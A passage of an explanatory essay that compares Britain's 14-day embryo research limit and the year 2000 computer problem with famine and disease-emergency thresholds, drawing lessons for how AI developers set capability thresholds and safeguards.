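Britain's limit on embryo research was a fixed number of days, so applying it did not require anyone to detect a change in the embryo. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. Its 1984 report proposed that no one should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979. Parliament made it law in 1990, with criminal penalties and a licensing authority that inspects laboratories.

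At about 14 or 15 days, a faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body's main axis will form. An embryo can rarely split into identical twins after this, so some people see the streak as the start of an individual. But development is continuous, and others would have set the limit at fertilisation, the first nerve cells or the ability to feel pain. Warnock later explained that the committee chose a number of days partly because anyone can count to 14.

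The 14-day limit barely restricted research for three decades. In 1984, scientists could keep an embryo alive outside the body for little more than a week, and nobody could show what research on day 15 would achieve. Accepting a firm limit also helped scientists, because it reassured some of the public and let the work continue when Parliament might have banned it. In February 1985, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, though it ran out of time.

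The 14-day limit on embryo research was somewhat arbitrary, but it could hold because people did not have to agree on why 14 days was right. Opponents of the research could see it as better than no limit, and scientists could see it as better than a ban. Inspectors could check compliance from a laboratory's records without deciding when life begins. Other countries copied the limit, and by 2016 at least 12 had put it into law.

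That year, teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Within days, some ethicists and scientists proposed reviewing the limit. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos for longer from its list of prohibited work. A Dutch government advisory council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator backed the same limit in 2024.

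People had thus accepted a strict rule when its limit was still out of reach and reopened it when it began to matter, much as Anthropic did with its higher thresholds. But reviewing a rule in light of new evidence can be sensible, and until scientists could approach the limit, they had little idea what they might learn beyond it, such as why so many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks. The limit remained in force during the debate.

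New techniques have also made counting days less useful. Since the early 2020s, scientists have built embryo-like structures from stem cells. These were never fertilised, so there is no fertilisation date to count from, and an eight-day-old structure may resemble a 14-day embryo. Regulators must either judge how closely a structure resembles an embryo, which brings back the disputes that counting avoided, or write separate rules.

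### The year 2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program could subtract a birth year of 60 from 99 and correctly get an age of 39, but in 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. People knew when most of the failures would happen, but not how many programs would fail or how badly.

Even so, organisations started late. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published warnings in the 1970s, but most programmers assumed that someone would replace their software before 2000. Large repair programmes began only in the mid-1990s. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline.

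Because the date was fixed, managers could plan backwards from it. The US government told its agencies to repair their essential systems by the end of March 1999, which left nine months for tests and late repairs, and about 92% of those systems met that deadline. Engineers could measure the danger in advance by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what happened. Regulators asked companies to publish their progress, and Congress passed a law to protect firms that shared information about faults.

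The US Commerce Department estimated that Y2K repairs cost the United States about $100 billion, and a widely quoted forecast put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many companies also replaced old equipment and counted that as repair.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The American military briefly lost the ability to process some spy-satellite data. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error for months.

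People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. He thought it would often have been cheaper to fix minor systems after they failed. Defenders reply that engineers found and corrected serious faults beforehand. Countries that started late also benefited from software that manufacturers had already repaired, and some relied less on computers.

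The quiet outcome is compatible with both views. The tests with the clock set forward are better evidence. If an unrepaired payment system crashed in the test, repairing it was worthwhile, whatever happened in other countries. If an office program would only have printed the wrong year on a letter, an expensive inspection was probably a waste. Both kinds of case existed, but there is no known reliable count of them, so the total saved by the repairs remains uncertain. AI developers that add a safeguard early will face the same difficulty, because if the safeguard works, the outcome will look the same as if the danger had never been real.

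### Detected thresholds and fixed lines

| Case | Who set the threshold | How people identify it | What it led to | When action came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine in Somalia | Aid agencies and their partners | Surveys of food, malnutrition and deaths | More money, with no duty to provide it | Mostly after the declaration, when perhaps half the victims had died |
| Disease emergencies | WHO and its member states | Spread of the disease (2009); expert judgement (Ebola and Covid-19) | Advice to governments and, in 2009, vaccine purchases | After hundreds of deaths from Ebola; for Covid-19, many governments acted weeks after the alarm |
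| Embryo research | A British committee, then Parliament | A count of days | A legal duty to stop | Decades before anyone could reach the limit |
| Year 2000 problem | Nobody; it followed from how programs stored dates | The calendar | Repairs and tests | Mostly before the deadline, after a late start |

When people had to detect the threshold, harm built up while they gathered evidence and argued. They spent little time deciding whether they had reached a line or date they knew in advance, and most complied. The climate games had a similar result.

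However, the two successful cases had another advantage besides a line known in advance. No physical harm accumulated as embryologists approached day 14, and most faulty programs worked normally until they had to handle dates in 2000. Famine and disease cause harm as they develop, so setting a date in advance would not have been enough to protect Somalia.

Aid agencies can set deadlines for decisions even when a crisis develops gradually. Bailey recommends "crisis calendars" that identify when each kind of help would still arrive in time. If a herder's animals will start dying in February and fodder takes two months to deliver, the agency has to decide by December whether to send it, using whatever evidence it has.

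These four cases can suggest how thresholds cause delay or help people prepare, but they were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often either happens. People remember a famine that aid reached too late and a computer failure that never happened, while many thresholds that worked adequately, or that everyone ignored, have left little trace. To measure the frequency, a researcher would have to list all the thresholds of a certain kind, such as every official drought trigger in a region, before looking at the results.

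AI developers can test for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, so a capability threshold does not have to rely on counting victims, as the famine criteria do. But a test score is only a rough guide to what a model might help someone do, while a death rate measures harm directly. AI companies also mostly judge their own models, whereas a committee chosen for its independence reviews famine classifications.

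A limit on training computation resembles the 14-day rule in that both set a number people can count. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models within the same computation limit, a problem the 14-day rule does not have. Embryologists also gave up very little by accepting the rule, because they could not then grow embryos for that long. Leading AI companies are already close to several of their limits, and stopping could cost them billions of dollars.

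A bank that ignored its faulty software in the 1990s would have suffered many of the consequences itself, whereas an AI company that neglects a safeguard passes much of the risk to other people. The AI company can also bring the dangerous date forward by working faster, while none of the bank's competitors could make the year 2000 arrive early. Nobody can find out when the dangerous date for AI is by setting a computer's clock ahead.
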